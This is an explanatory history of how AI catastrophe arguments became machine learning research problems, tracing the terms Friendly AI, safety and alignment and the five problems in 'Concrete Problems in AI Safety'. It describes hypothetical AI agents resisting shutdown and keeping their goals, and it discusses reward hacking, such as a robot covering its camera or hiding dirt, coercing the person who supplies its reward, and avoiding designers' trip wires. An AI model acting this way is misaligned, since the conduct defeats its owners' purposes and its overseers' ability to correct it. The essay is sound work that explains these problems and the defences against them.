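# Recasting AI risk as machine learning problems: the strategy, the theorems and what was gained and lost

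## The early arguments and why machine learning researchers set them aside

From about 2014, people who believed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe began to restate their case as problems that machine learning researchers could study with experiments or proofs. Machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data, had by then produced most of the visible progress in AI. The older case came largely from philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists outside the mainstream. It concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most machine learning researchers had ignored it, some because they thought it was wrong, but many because it did not look like anything they knew how to work on.

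### The argument by 2014

The oldest piece comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

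Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that proviso. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build advanced AI safely. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values. He later suggested pointing such a system at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought faster. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, read this as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, and note that he did not specify how much agreement would be enough. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the field stopped using the name Friendly AI.

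The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) asked what a goal-seeking machine would do, whatever its goal. In the talk that went with his paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot that picks the actions most likely to produce chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The same reasoning favours gathering resources, making copies of itself and keeping its goal unaltered. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". He borrowed from economics to argue that powerful systems would reason this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of value, called a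 utility function.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this argument. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with most of what people want. He also weakened the economic step, noting that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument the form in which most outsiders met it. That version rests on four premises.

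1. **Intelligence and goals can vary independently.** Almost any level of skill at prediction and planning could go with almost any final goal, including the goal of calculating digits of pi. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
2. **Most stated goals omit things people value.** A machine that pursues exactly the goal its designers wrote down may destroy what they forgot to mention.
3. **Very different goals favour the same means.** Staying in operation, keeping one's goal, becoming more capable and acquiring resources all help with nearly any goal. This is instrumental convergence.
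4. **People could not correct a far more capable agent.** An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, and with a large enough lead in ability it would succeed.

Bostrom concluded that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", because people are made of usable matter and depend on much more of it. The charity evaluator GiveWell quoted that passage in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), its first survey of the subject.

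Orthogonality only removes the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would also be wise. Bostrom defended it as a claim about what is possible in principle, and he was explicit that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. The argument depends mostly on the last premise, that the machine would get far ahead of everyone before anyone could respond. The usual reason for expecting that was Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-speed transition more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one.

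### How machine learning works as a discipline

A program that recognises handwritten digits, for example, might receive a grayscale image 64 pixels square as a list of 4,096 numbers. It multiplies these by adjustable numbers, called weights, through several layers, and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The researcher supplies training data, which are images labelled with the right answers, and a loss function, which measures the gap between the program's answer and the right one as a single number. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss. A loss function is one kind of objective function, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Because a program might memorise its training data, the researcher judges it on test data, which are examples not used in training.

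Reinforcement learning deals with actions. Here nobody supplies right answers; the program receives a reward, a number that arrives as it acts, and learns to choose actions that bring a large total over time. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward for each step. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent maximises the expected value of

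r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. In a video game the states are roughly what appears on the screen, the actions are the joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. Anything outside those lists does not exist as far as the model is concerned.

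What researchers publish about such systems also follows a pattern. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that had grown out of GiveWell, interviewed three young researchers who a year later helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that split the catastrophe argument into five research problems. The notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), include an outline of a common type of academic paper:

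1. Algorithm A is the best available method, and it can do task X.
2. A cannot do a related task, Y.
3. Y is interesting, in itself or for what it might lead to.
4. A change to A produces a new algorithm, A′.
5. On a toy example, A′ does Y.

Amodei was then working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. By his account, the best systems got about 6 or 7 per cent of words wrong in a quiet room and about 30 per cent wrong in a noisy one. Researchers could try, for example, to reduce errors on noisy speech by adding noise to clean recordings and training on those, then check whether the error rate fell.

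An experiment of this sort was the usual contribution. Some researchers instead built benchmarks, which are shared data sets and scores for comparing methods, such as ImageNet for image classification. Others proved theorems, for instance about how much data a learning problem requires. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, criticised parts of this system. He said that papers often computed their performance figures in such different ways that readers learned little from comparing them, and that the two main conferences tended to send a paper for review to whoever had written the most recent similar one, which rewarded small steps. Students who wanted a top academic job needed about fifteen first-author papers, so they favoured problems for which data already existed. An argument that did not lend itself to such papers could still be good, but a graduate student would have been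 unwise to spend three years on it.

### Why the premises did not fit

The orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are independent, is a claim about all possible minds, so no experiment on one system could settle it. Bostrom supported it with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and with arguments about whether moral facts would motivate whoever understood them. Machine learning researchers already partly assume the thesis in their work, since the same network will reduce whatever loss function they write down. Reviewers would probably have read a paper defending it as a restatement, in philosophical vocabulary, of something they already assumed.

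The premise about omitted values came much closer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave it a nearly mathematical form in 2014, in a comment that GiveWell reproduced. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Consider a factory controller whose objective is output alone, and suppose that releasing a little more hot water into the river allows the machines to run a little faster. However small the gain, the best solution under that objective releases as much as the pipes will carry, because the fish have no term in the sum. (If the discharge had no effect on output, the controller would have no reason to raise it. The trouble comes from the link between the two.)

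Even so, a paper needed a task that could be scored, and nobody could score "do what people actually value". The field measured success by the objective, and by that measure the controller has succeeded. To show the failure, a researcher would have needed a second measure that the system did not optimise, and a real algorithm that did well on the objective but badly on the second measure. The literature instead offered thought experiments, such as paperclip factories that consumed the Earth. Steinhardt, whom GiveWell also quoted, saw why ordinary training would not solve the problem. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can notice them, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. Machine learning researchers would recognise this as a problem of learning from scarce and unreliable labels, but in 2014 hardly anyone had posed it that way.

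The argument for instrumental convergence deliberately didn't specify a particular algorithm. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care whether a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since all of them faced the same pressures. This generality appealed to philosophers, but it gave experimenters no specific system to test. Bostrom also wrote of "a wide range of final goals" without saying how wide the range was or how likely each goal was, so researchers had no quantity to estimate. Mathematicians later supplied a distribution over goals and proved theorems about it.

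The claim that people could not correct a far more capable agent was the hardest to translate into a machine learning problem, since no such agent existed. It also conflicted with the way researchers worked. Amodei described his routine as building a system, testing it, guessing at the causes of its errors and changing it. Bostrom warned that this routine would fail with a superintelligent agent, because the agent would resist changes once it was running and its makers would get only one attempt. If he was right, nobody would be around to study the failure, so researchers who learned from failures could do little with his warning.

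### What researchers said against it

Some objections concerned the facts. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) reports that Dietterich, a leading machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, saw no evidence that a runaway chain of self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. His example was CALO, a learning assistant funded by the American military research agency DARPA in the 2000s, which could run for about a week before it filled its disks. He also saw little money in automating what people already do well. His doubt about self-improvement challenged the right part of the argument, since the last premise needs a large and sudden lead. The CALO example was weaker because it reflected the engineering of that decade and gave no reason to think the limit would last.

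A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had already considered the question in 2008 and 2009. One of its subgroups reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Russell remembered the panel concluding mainly that the technology was too far off to matter yet. The subgroup's wording was slightly more receptive, and it called for more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Dietterich, a panel member, found the meeting interesting but short on concrete results.

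Others doubted that the premises described real software. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members who shouted that economics does not describe intelligence, and others who said that the drives would arise only in evolved systems, or only in systems built on logic. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, made a stronger version of this kind of objection. It argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its designers gave it to search. No amount of computing power would lead the program to guard its plug, because guarding a plug is not a chess move. This is correct about chess programs, and about any agent whose MDP contains no off-switch, but Omohundro was talking about a robot that can model its surroundings and act on them. The two sides disagreed less about logic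 than about whether anyone would build such a robot, which GiveWell listed as an open question.

The best-known public exchange was an online discussion at Edge.org in 2014. It opened with *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion that serves an elite. Russell complained that many contributors were answering bad arguments about machines that wake up and turn evil, and ignoring the argument about badly chosen objectives. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) makes a similar complaint and suggests that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. GiveWell searched for more sophisticated objections, decided that the Edge discussion was representative, and found it largely unconvincing. This assessment was not entirely neutral, because GiveWell's scientific advisers on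 the subject, Amodei and Steinhardt, already thought the risk deserved research.

Russell had been franker about his colleagues earlier that year, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*. He said they associated the topic with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Some took it for a technophobic attack on their life's work, and nearly all had more immediate problems to solve. None of this bears on whether the premises are true, and better arguments for them would not have changed much of it.

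Dietterich said that the AI community considered safety work legitimate, even if funders preferred to pay for new capabilities. He mentioned work by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld at the University of Washington on whether a program could follow something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They found it very hard for a program to decide whether an action would lead, directly or indirectly, to someone's injury. Russell thought that the main obstacle to research on the larger risk was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, and guessed that they would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results out of it. He expected much help from government science funders only after that, and thought that earlier money from DARPA or the National Science Foundation was conceivable but unlikely.

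## How "Friendly AI" became "AI safety" and "alignment"

Russell attributed some of his colleagues' indifference to the argument's association with science fiction and people without technical credentials. Its proponents could not quickly acquire credentials, but they could rename themselves and their subject. They did so several times between 2012 and 2018, and they argued about the changes in public, so many of their reasons are on record.

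### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

The Singularity Institute was named after the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machines smarter than people would change the world faster than anyone could predict. Its official purpose from 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and futurism. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. Some histories, including the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, date the change to 2012, probably because the summit was sold that year.

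The institute needed a new name because people confused it with Singularity University, and its market research helps explain why it chose such a dull one. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI pointed to university departments as models, including the Stanford AI Laboratory. It expected complaints that "MIRI" did not describe its work in any detail, and said this was an advantage.

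MIRI's activities were changing too. It had passed its courses on rational thinking to another organisation, and *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), a notice about its new website, described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The new home page prominently featured MIRI's research and research advisers. MIRI said its mission, to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, had not changed.

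MIRI also still called the subject "Friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote a philosophy article with Bostrom titled *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Even sympathetic readers found the term unclear. In May 2012 a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, complained in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* that it had several conflicting definitions. One covered any AI created with specified motivations. The contributor argued that Yudkowsky must have meant more than this, because a designer can specify the wrong motivations. But if he meant an AI whose goals were an ideal extrapolation of human values, then an AI with a slightly flawed version of those values would not count, even if it did a great deal of good.

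### The 2014 argument over "Friendly AI"

In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked what MIRI should call its research. He worried that "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical and made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*. He tried to imagine how people would react to each alternative. Most of them included "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which means a system able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do.

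| Candidate | What he liked about it | The reaction he considered |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, AGI safety | Easy to understand, and governments like to say they fund safety | AI researchers: "so you think our work is unsafe", or "that is impossible" |
| High-assurance AGI | Engineers already use the term for autopilot and Mars rover software | AI researchers: nobody could be that sure of an AGI |
| AGI control, superintelligence control | Containing a machine sounds more feasible than making a free one safe | People concerned about sentient robots: this is slavery |
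| Ethical AGI | Nothing in particular | It sounds like philosophy, assumes that objective moral facts exist, and suggests that the work is mostly choosing goals |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | It sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

He was not very worried that researchers would take offence at "AGI safety". A friend had raised the concern, but he had never heard anyone react that way, and researchers already worked on things like "safe reinforcement learning" without upsetting their colleagues. He was more worried that they would call the goal impossible. He answered that people had often done things that once looked impossible, and that the whole world was not going to promise never to build AGI, but he admitted that this was "probably not all that reassuring". He settled on "AGI safety" as the term he disliked least.

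A commenter whom Muehlhauser called Toby agreed that the old name needed replacing. He talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, and he said he could never use "Friendly AI" there without seriously undermining his own points. This did not surprise him, since as far as he remembered the term had not been chosen with policymakers or academics in mind.

Yudkowsky objected to "safe" because he thought it suggested that AI was dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that MIRI planned to add a part to restrain it, like Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a person. He believed that the vast majority of self-improving systems would be indifferent to people, and that nobody could fix such a system by patching it. Designers would have to build the system from the ground up around goals very close to what people would want on reflection.

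He also disliked the word's associations. Most of MIRI's supporters were enthusiastic about technology. In their view, opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had appealed to safety and kept raising the standard until the technology was nearly dead. He asked readers to imagine a campaign for "safe" nuclear plants to replace existing ones. Opponents of nuclear power would not believe that the new plants were safe, and its defenders would take the word as an insult to the old ones. He preferred a name that did not sound like anything, perhaps one with Greek or Latin roots, or failing that "high-assurance AI".

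Muehlhauser replied that most of this applied to "safe AGI" and not to "AGI safety". Bruce Schneier, a security expert Yudkowsky had mentioned, might refuse to support "safe computing", but he was happy to work in computer security, because that phrase implies only a reasonable degree of protection. Muehlhauser also thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience. MIRI was short of brilliant researchers, and if it could attract them, technology enthusiasts would then give money. He conceded that "safety" might make people think of patches, but he could correct that once they were listening, whereas many clever or influential people stopped listening when they heard "Friendly AI".

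He admitted, though, that the name was only one of several things that put researchers off. A new name would not fix the others, which included a tone that academics found shockingly arrogant and MIRI's apparent unfamiliarity with related work. The evidence on both sides was also thin. Muehlhauser relied on conversations with AI researchers, Toby on conversations with officials, and Yudkowsky on a general picture of how technology enthusiasts think. Somebody set up a poll, but it could only measure what LessWrong readers liked or guessed others would like.

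Some readers worried instead that "safety" described a smaller goal than Friendly AI, which was supposed to do much more than avoid harm. One wrote that the safest AGI would be one that people used only to automate work they already did. Readers also proposed over a dozen other names, including "benign", "humane", "stable" and "human-compatible" AI, but nobody seems to have suggested "aligned".

### Where "alignment" came from

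On 18 November 2014, MIRI still used the term "AGI safety" in its response to the Edge discussion. Russell also replied to the discussion that month, and his reply included his point about variables that an objective leaves out. He said the field should stop aiming for pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem and compared it to containment in nuclear fusion research, which fusion scientists treat as part of their own work. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, reproduced much of the reply on its website and presented the words of Russell, a leading textbook author, as a description of its own position.

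The phrase avoided several of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. It described a mismatch between what a system optimises and what people value, without implying that anyone was building unsafe machines or that a machine had to be nice. It also applied to weak systems. In a later essay for Edge, Russell mentioned risks to the whole species, but said a "much more immediate reason" for the research was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values.

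Russell also suggested a method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what rewards would explain the behaviour. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner wants coffee at that time of day, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values vary from place to place. But machine learning researchers could start from an existing technique.

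One reader of Russell's reply thought the phrase could have commercial appeal. A firm with a stock-trading program that rewrote its own code would want proof that the rewritten program still had the goal of making the firm money. The reader suggested that MIRI could attract companies and academics with no interest in the fate of humanity by presenting its research that way.

It is still unclear who first used "alignment" as a name for the field. MIRI's drafts of its research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, though earlier drafts had already described systems "reliably aligned with the intentions of" their programmers. MIRI called the finished paper "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". One person recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI that year. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the value alignment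 problem, and a third remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word. When asked at an event years later, Russell said he had not coined it. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had published a paper on value alignment in 2002, but few people cited it, and nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from them.

The dates suggest that MIRI did not get the word from Russell's published reply. MIRI's post of 18 November mentions the reply only in an update, so the reply probably appeared after the post, and MIRI had changed its drafts by the 20th. If MIRI took the word from the reply, it revised its terminology within about two days. It seems more likely that people were already using the word in conversation, which would also explain why they remember its origin differently.

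### "Robust and beneficial"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a larger meeting in Puerto Rico than the one Russell had proposed. FLI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), paid for it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reports that AI leaders and researchers from other disciplines discussed the opportunities and problems that AI would bring, and left with a set of research priorities. FLI published an open letter supporting such research on 11 January.

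The signatories called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". In engineering, a robust system keeps working under conditions its designers did not expect, and no AI researcher would object to that. "Beneficial" set an aim for the field without criticizing anyone's work. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* by Galef (2015), presented the research as an addition to work on making AI more capable, so signing did not commit anyone to stopping or slowing down. The letter, on the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* page, mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. It lists economics, law, philosophy and computer security among the relevant subjects, and ends by pointing to "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

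The accompanying article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), also called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out those directions, starting with the short term. It covered AI's effects on jobs and the law on self-driving cars before turning to software, where the main questions were whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification is right, whether outsiders can tamper with the system, and whether people can still correct it once it is running. Bostrom's fear that people could not correct a far more capable agent had become one item in a list of engineering requirements. The article discussed machines that might outperform people at most intellectual tasks later, under long-term priorities.

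This allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign the same letter. Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, had doubted that runaway self-improvement was likely, while Yudkowsky thought it was likely and might kill everyone. Both signed, as did Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers at the launch. The total number of signatures later passed 8,000. People who signed thought the research was worth doing, which was new for a field that had mostly ignored the subject, but we can't infer from their signatures how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

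Muehlhauser had worried that "beneficial" would sound like the language of cranks. It does not seem to have put off the people he most wanted to reach, I suspect largely because of the names on the letter. The version in AAAI's magazine was by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), ten people from universities, Microsoft, DeepMind and the start-up Vicarious. None of them worked for MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

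### "Alignment" becomes the name of a field

Russell (2017) used both "value alignment" and "provably beneficial AI" in slides from January of that year. The second term came with a plan for a theorem. Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that a robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. They would then gradually make the assumptions more realistic.

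Paul Christiano, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, took longer to adopt "alignment". In 2016 he still preferred "AI control" for the task of making sure that AI systems do not competently pursue the wrong thing, and his blog had that name. By 2018 he had renamed the blog "AI Alignment". In April of that year he defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition is narrower than Russell's. It counts an assistant as aligned if it misunderstands a request but is trying to help. It also counts an assistant that faithfully helps its operator rob a bank, although that assistant would fail Russell's test of serving human values. Christiano had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right word, but he wanted a name that separated the problem from working out what people want and from settling questions in philosophy.

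Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the AI Alignment Newsletter in the same month. MIRI's researchers had been using a site called the Agent Foundations Forum, named after their own approach, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, explained that agent foundations was only one approach and that people working on other approaches needed to be able to talk to each other. "Alignment" was broad enough to cover them all. The test version of the AI Alignment Forum opened on 10 July, and the full launch was announced on 29 October, with introductory material for newcomers to technical research (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*).

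The founders were no less worried than before. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *AI Alignment Forum* quotes them as saying that their first priority was "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". During the test period, only people the administrators had invited could post, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had argued about "Friendly AI" four years earlier.

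## How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" divided the argument into five research problems

In June 2016 six machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems organised around the idea of an "accident". Several of the problems came from the older argument about badly chosen goals. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google AI research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a laboratory then about six months old. A year earlier Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had discussed with Open Philanthropy what a normal paper in their field looked like, and they now tried to make such papers possible. For each problem, the six researchers described a failure, discussed existing work and proposed experiments that others could run.

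### Accidents

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says an accident happens when someone has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and builds a system for it that does something harmful and unexpected. It would be an accident if a factory turned the Earth into paperclips, or if a medical program gave a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor checked it. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. It also does not depend on how intelligent the system is, which Amodei intended. When Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, asked him about the dangers of superhuman AI, he answered that the paper was about what can go wrong with a system, not how powerful the system is.

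The authors sorted accidents by the point in the design process at which something goes wrong.

- **The objective is wrong.** The system would behave badly even with perfect learning and unlimited data, because it would only get better at the wrong thing. Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here.
- **The objective is too costly to evaluate often.** The designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot afford to check it every time, so the system has to guess in between. This is the problem of scalable supervision, which most of the paper calls scalable oversight.
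- **The learning goes wrong.** The objective is right, but the system makes harmful mistakes while it is still learning, or because it learned from unsuitable data. These are the problems of safe exploration and distributional shift.

A machine learning researcher would have found this arrangement familiar, since it follows the steps of training a system. A researcher could also work on any one of the five problems without believing that the other four mattered, whereas Bostrom's argument depended on all four of his premises.

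"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also cited three trends as reasons to expect the problems to get worse, without relying on Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers were making more use of reinforcement learning, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and people were giving systems more autonomy. A speech recogniser that only produces text can do limited harm, but a program that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone can step in. The paper used the same example throughout to make the problems easier to picture, an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

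### Negative side effects

Amodei and colleagues illustrated Bostrom's worry about omitted values with a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in its way. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will knock the vase over if that saves any time. The designer could penalize broken vases, but the robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every mishap in advance.

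The authors therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbing the environment. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact" in 2012, and they cited him. In a simple version, the robot maximises

R − λ · d(s, b)

where R is the reward for the task, s is the state the robot leaves behind, and b is the baseline, the state that a passive robot would have left. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and the constant λ sets how much disturbance counts against the task.

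Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while a detour takes 6 steps and spares it. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. Now add a penalty of λ for each object that differs from the baseline. The direct route changes both the box and the vase, so it scores 6 − 2λ. The detour changes only the box, so it scores 4 − λ. The detour scores higher than the direct route if λ is greater than 2, but if λ is greater than 4, it scores below zero and the robot does best by standing still. The designer has to find a value between 2 and 4, partly because the penalty also counts the one change the designer wanted.

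The baseline is harder to choose than the constant. The simplest baseline is the state of the room when the robot started, but then the robot also loses points for changes that people make. If someone puts a cup of coffee on a desk, the robot has a reason to take it away.

Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still solves this, because the coffee would have arrived anyway. But if the robot's job is to turn off a tap before a sink overflows, standing still would have flooded the room, so a dry floor counts as a disturbance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also noted that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all. If the comparison starts while the robot is carrying a heavy box, stopping might drop the box on someone's foot, so the formula would treat the injury as the normal course of events and a safe landing as interference. The paper suggested starting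 instead from a course of action that people already know to be safe, though not very efficient, and looking for improvements to it, which only helps when somebody can supply one.

The distance function is sensitive to how the designer describes the room, so a spinning fan can count as either a constant feature or something that changes all the time. Another idea was to keep the robot out of positions from which it could easily do harm, such as standing in a room full of electronics with a bucket of water. An existing measure called empowerment is roughly the amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to its surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses offers only two choices, so it counts as a single bit. If a bystander writes down everything the robot does, the robot has a lot of empowerment but very little impact. A robot trying to reduce its empowerment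 might even smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment much simpler than these puzzles, in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases that nobody has told it to avoid. The obstacles change in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise one safe path. If a general penalty worked there, researchers could try it in real environments and eventually on entirely new tasks. Success with the vases would be only weak evidence that the penalty would work for a machine that managed a power grid, because the distance measure d would then have to compare far more than vases.

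### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system scores highly on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. It may not do the job at all, whereas a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box has still moved the box. Earlier writers had mostly studied an extreme form called wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues treated wireheading as one case of a more general problem.

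Suppose the cleaning robot works for 10 steps and earns 1 point for each step in which it sees no mess. Cleaning the office takes 4 steps, after which the robot sees no mess for the remaining 6, so it earns 6 points. If it covers its camera at the start, it sees no mess in any of the 10 steps and earns 10. Covering the camera still earns more over a longer shift, with 100 points over 100 steps compared with 96 for cleaning. A robot that has tried everything will cover its camera and leave the office dirty, so it serves the owner worse than a less capable robot that never discovers this option and cleans the office.

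The designer could cap the total reward at 6, but then both plans earn the same and the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning. A 5-point penalty for covering the camera would reduce that plan's reward to 5, which is less than cleaning earns. But each fix deals with only one trick, and the robot can look for another. If it can sweep everything under a rug in 1 step, for example, it earns 9.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed several more general defences. One was to reward the agent according to the results it predicts for its plans. If the robot's model of the office represents the floor itself, and not just the camera image, it will still predict a dirty floor after the robot covers the camera, so that plan will earn nothing. This works only while the model is accurate and the robot cannot interfere with it. Another was a "trip wire", a loophole that designers deliberately leave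 open and monitor so that they can stop an agent that uses it. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that mistakes like the camera reward have general causes and are not just one designer's poor choice. The robot can see only part of the office, so any reward based on what it sees will be imperfect. A measure may also stop working once a system tries to increase it. A robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Every reward is also the output of some physical process that an agent could tamper with. Where a person supplies the reward, the agent might gain by coercing or harming that person. The paper has one sentence on this possibility, which is among the closest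 it comes to the older fears.

Game-playing agents were already exploiting bugs to win. Amodei later gave Wiblin an example from a boat race in which the agent earned points by hitting targets along the course. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but it found a small lagoon full of targets and kept circling in it without finishing.

The paper proposed experiments with more realistic versions of the delusion box. In a detailed physics simulation, for instance, an agent might be able to change the light around it to distort what its sensors detect. Researchers would then look for learning methods that kept the agent working on its task in the outside world.

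### Scalable supervision

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recast Steinhardt's worry about systems that never get evidence that their values are wrong as a shortage of feedback. The paper drew heavily on one of Christiano's blog essays about related questions.

The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone. In a conversation published by Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Amodei told Baum, a risk researcher, that if the robot asked everyone in the office about every object, the owner might as well do the cleaning. The robot needs to ask a few questions and work out the rest, including subtle cases such as a concert ticket, which is valuable until the concert is over.

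The paper's technical version of the problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but researchers judge it on the reward from all of them. If it practises 1,000 times and sees the reward in 100, it could learn from those 100 alone, but that would usually be very slow. The challenge is to use the other 900 as well. A cleaning robot, for example, might learn that visible dirt usually means an unhappy owner, and use dirt as a substitute for the owner's opinion. It also has to learn when the substitute fails. Hiding dirt under a rug makes the floor look clean but wouldn't please an owner who inspected it carefully, so occasional inspections should teach the robot not to do it.

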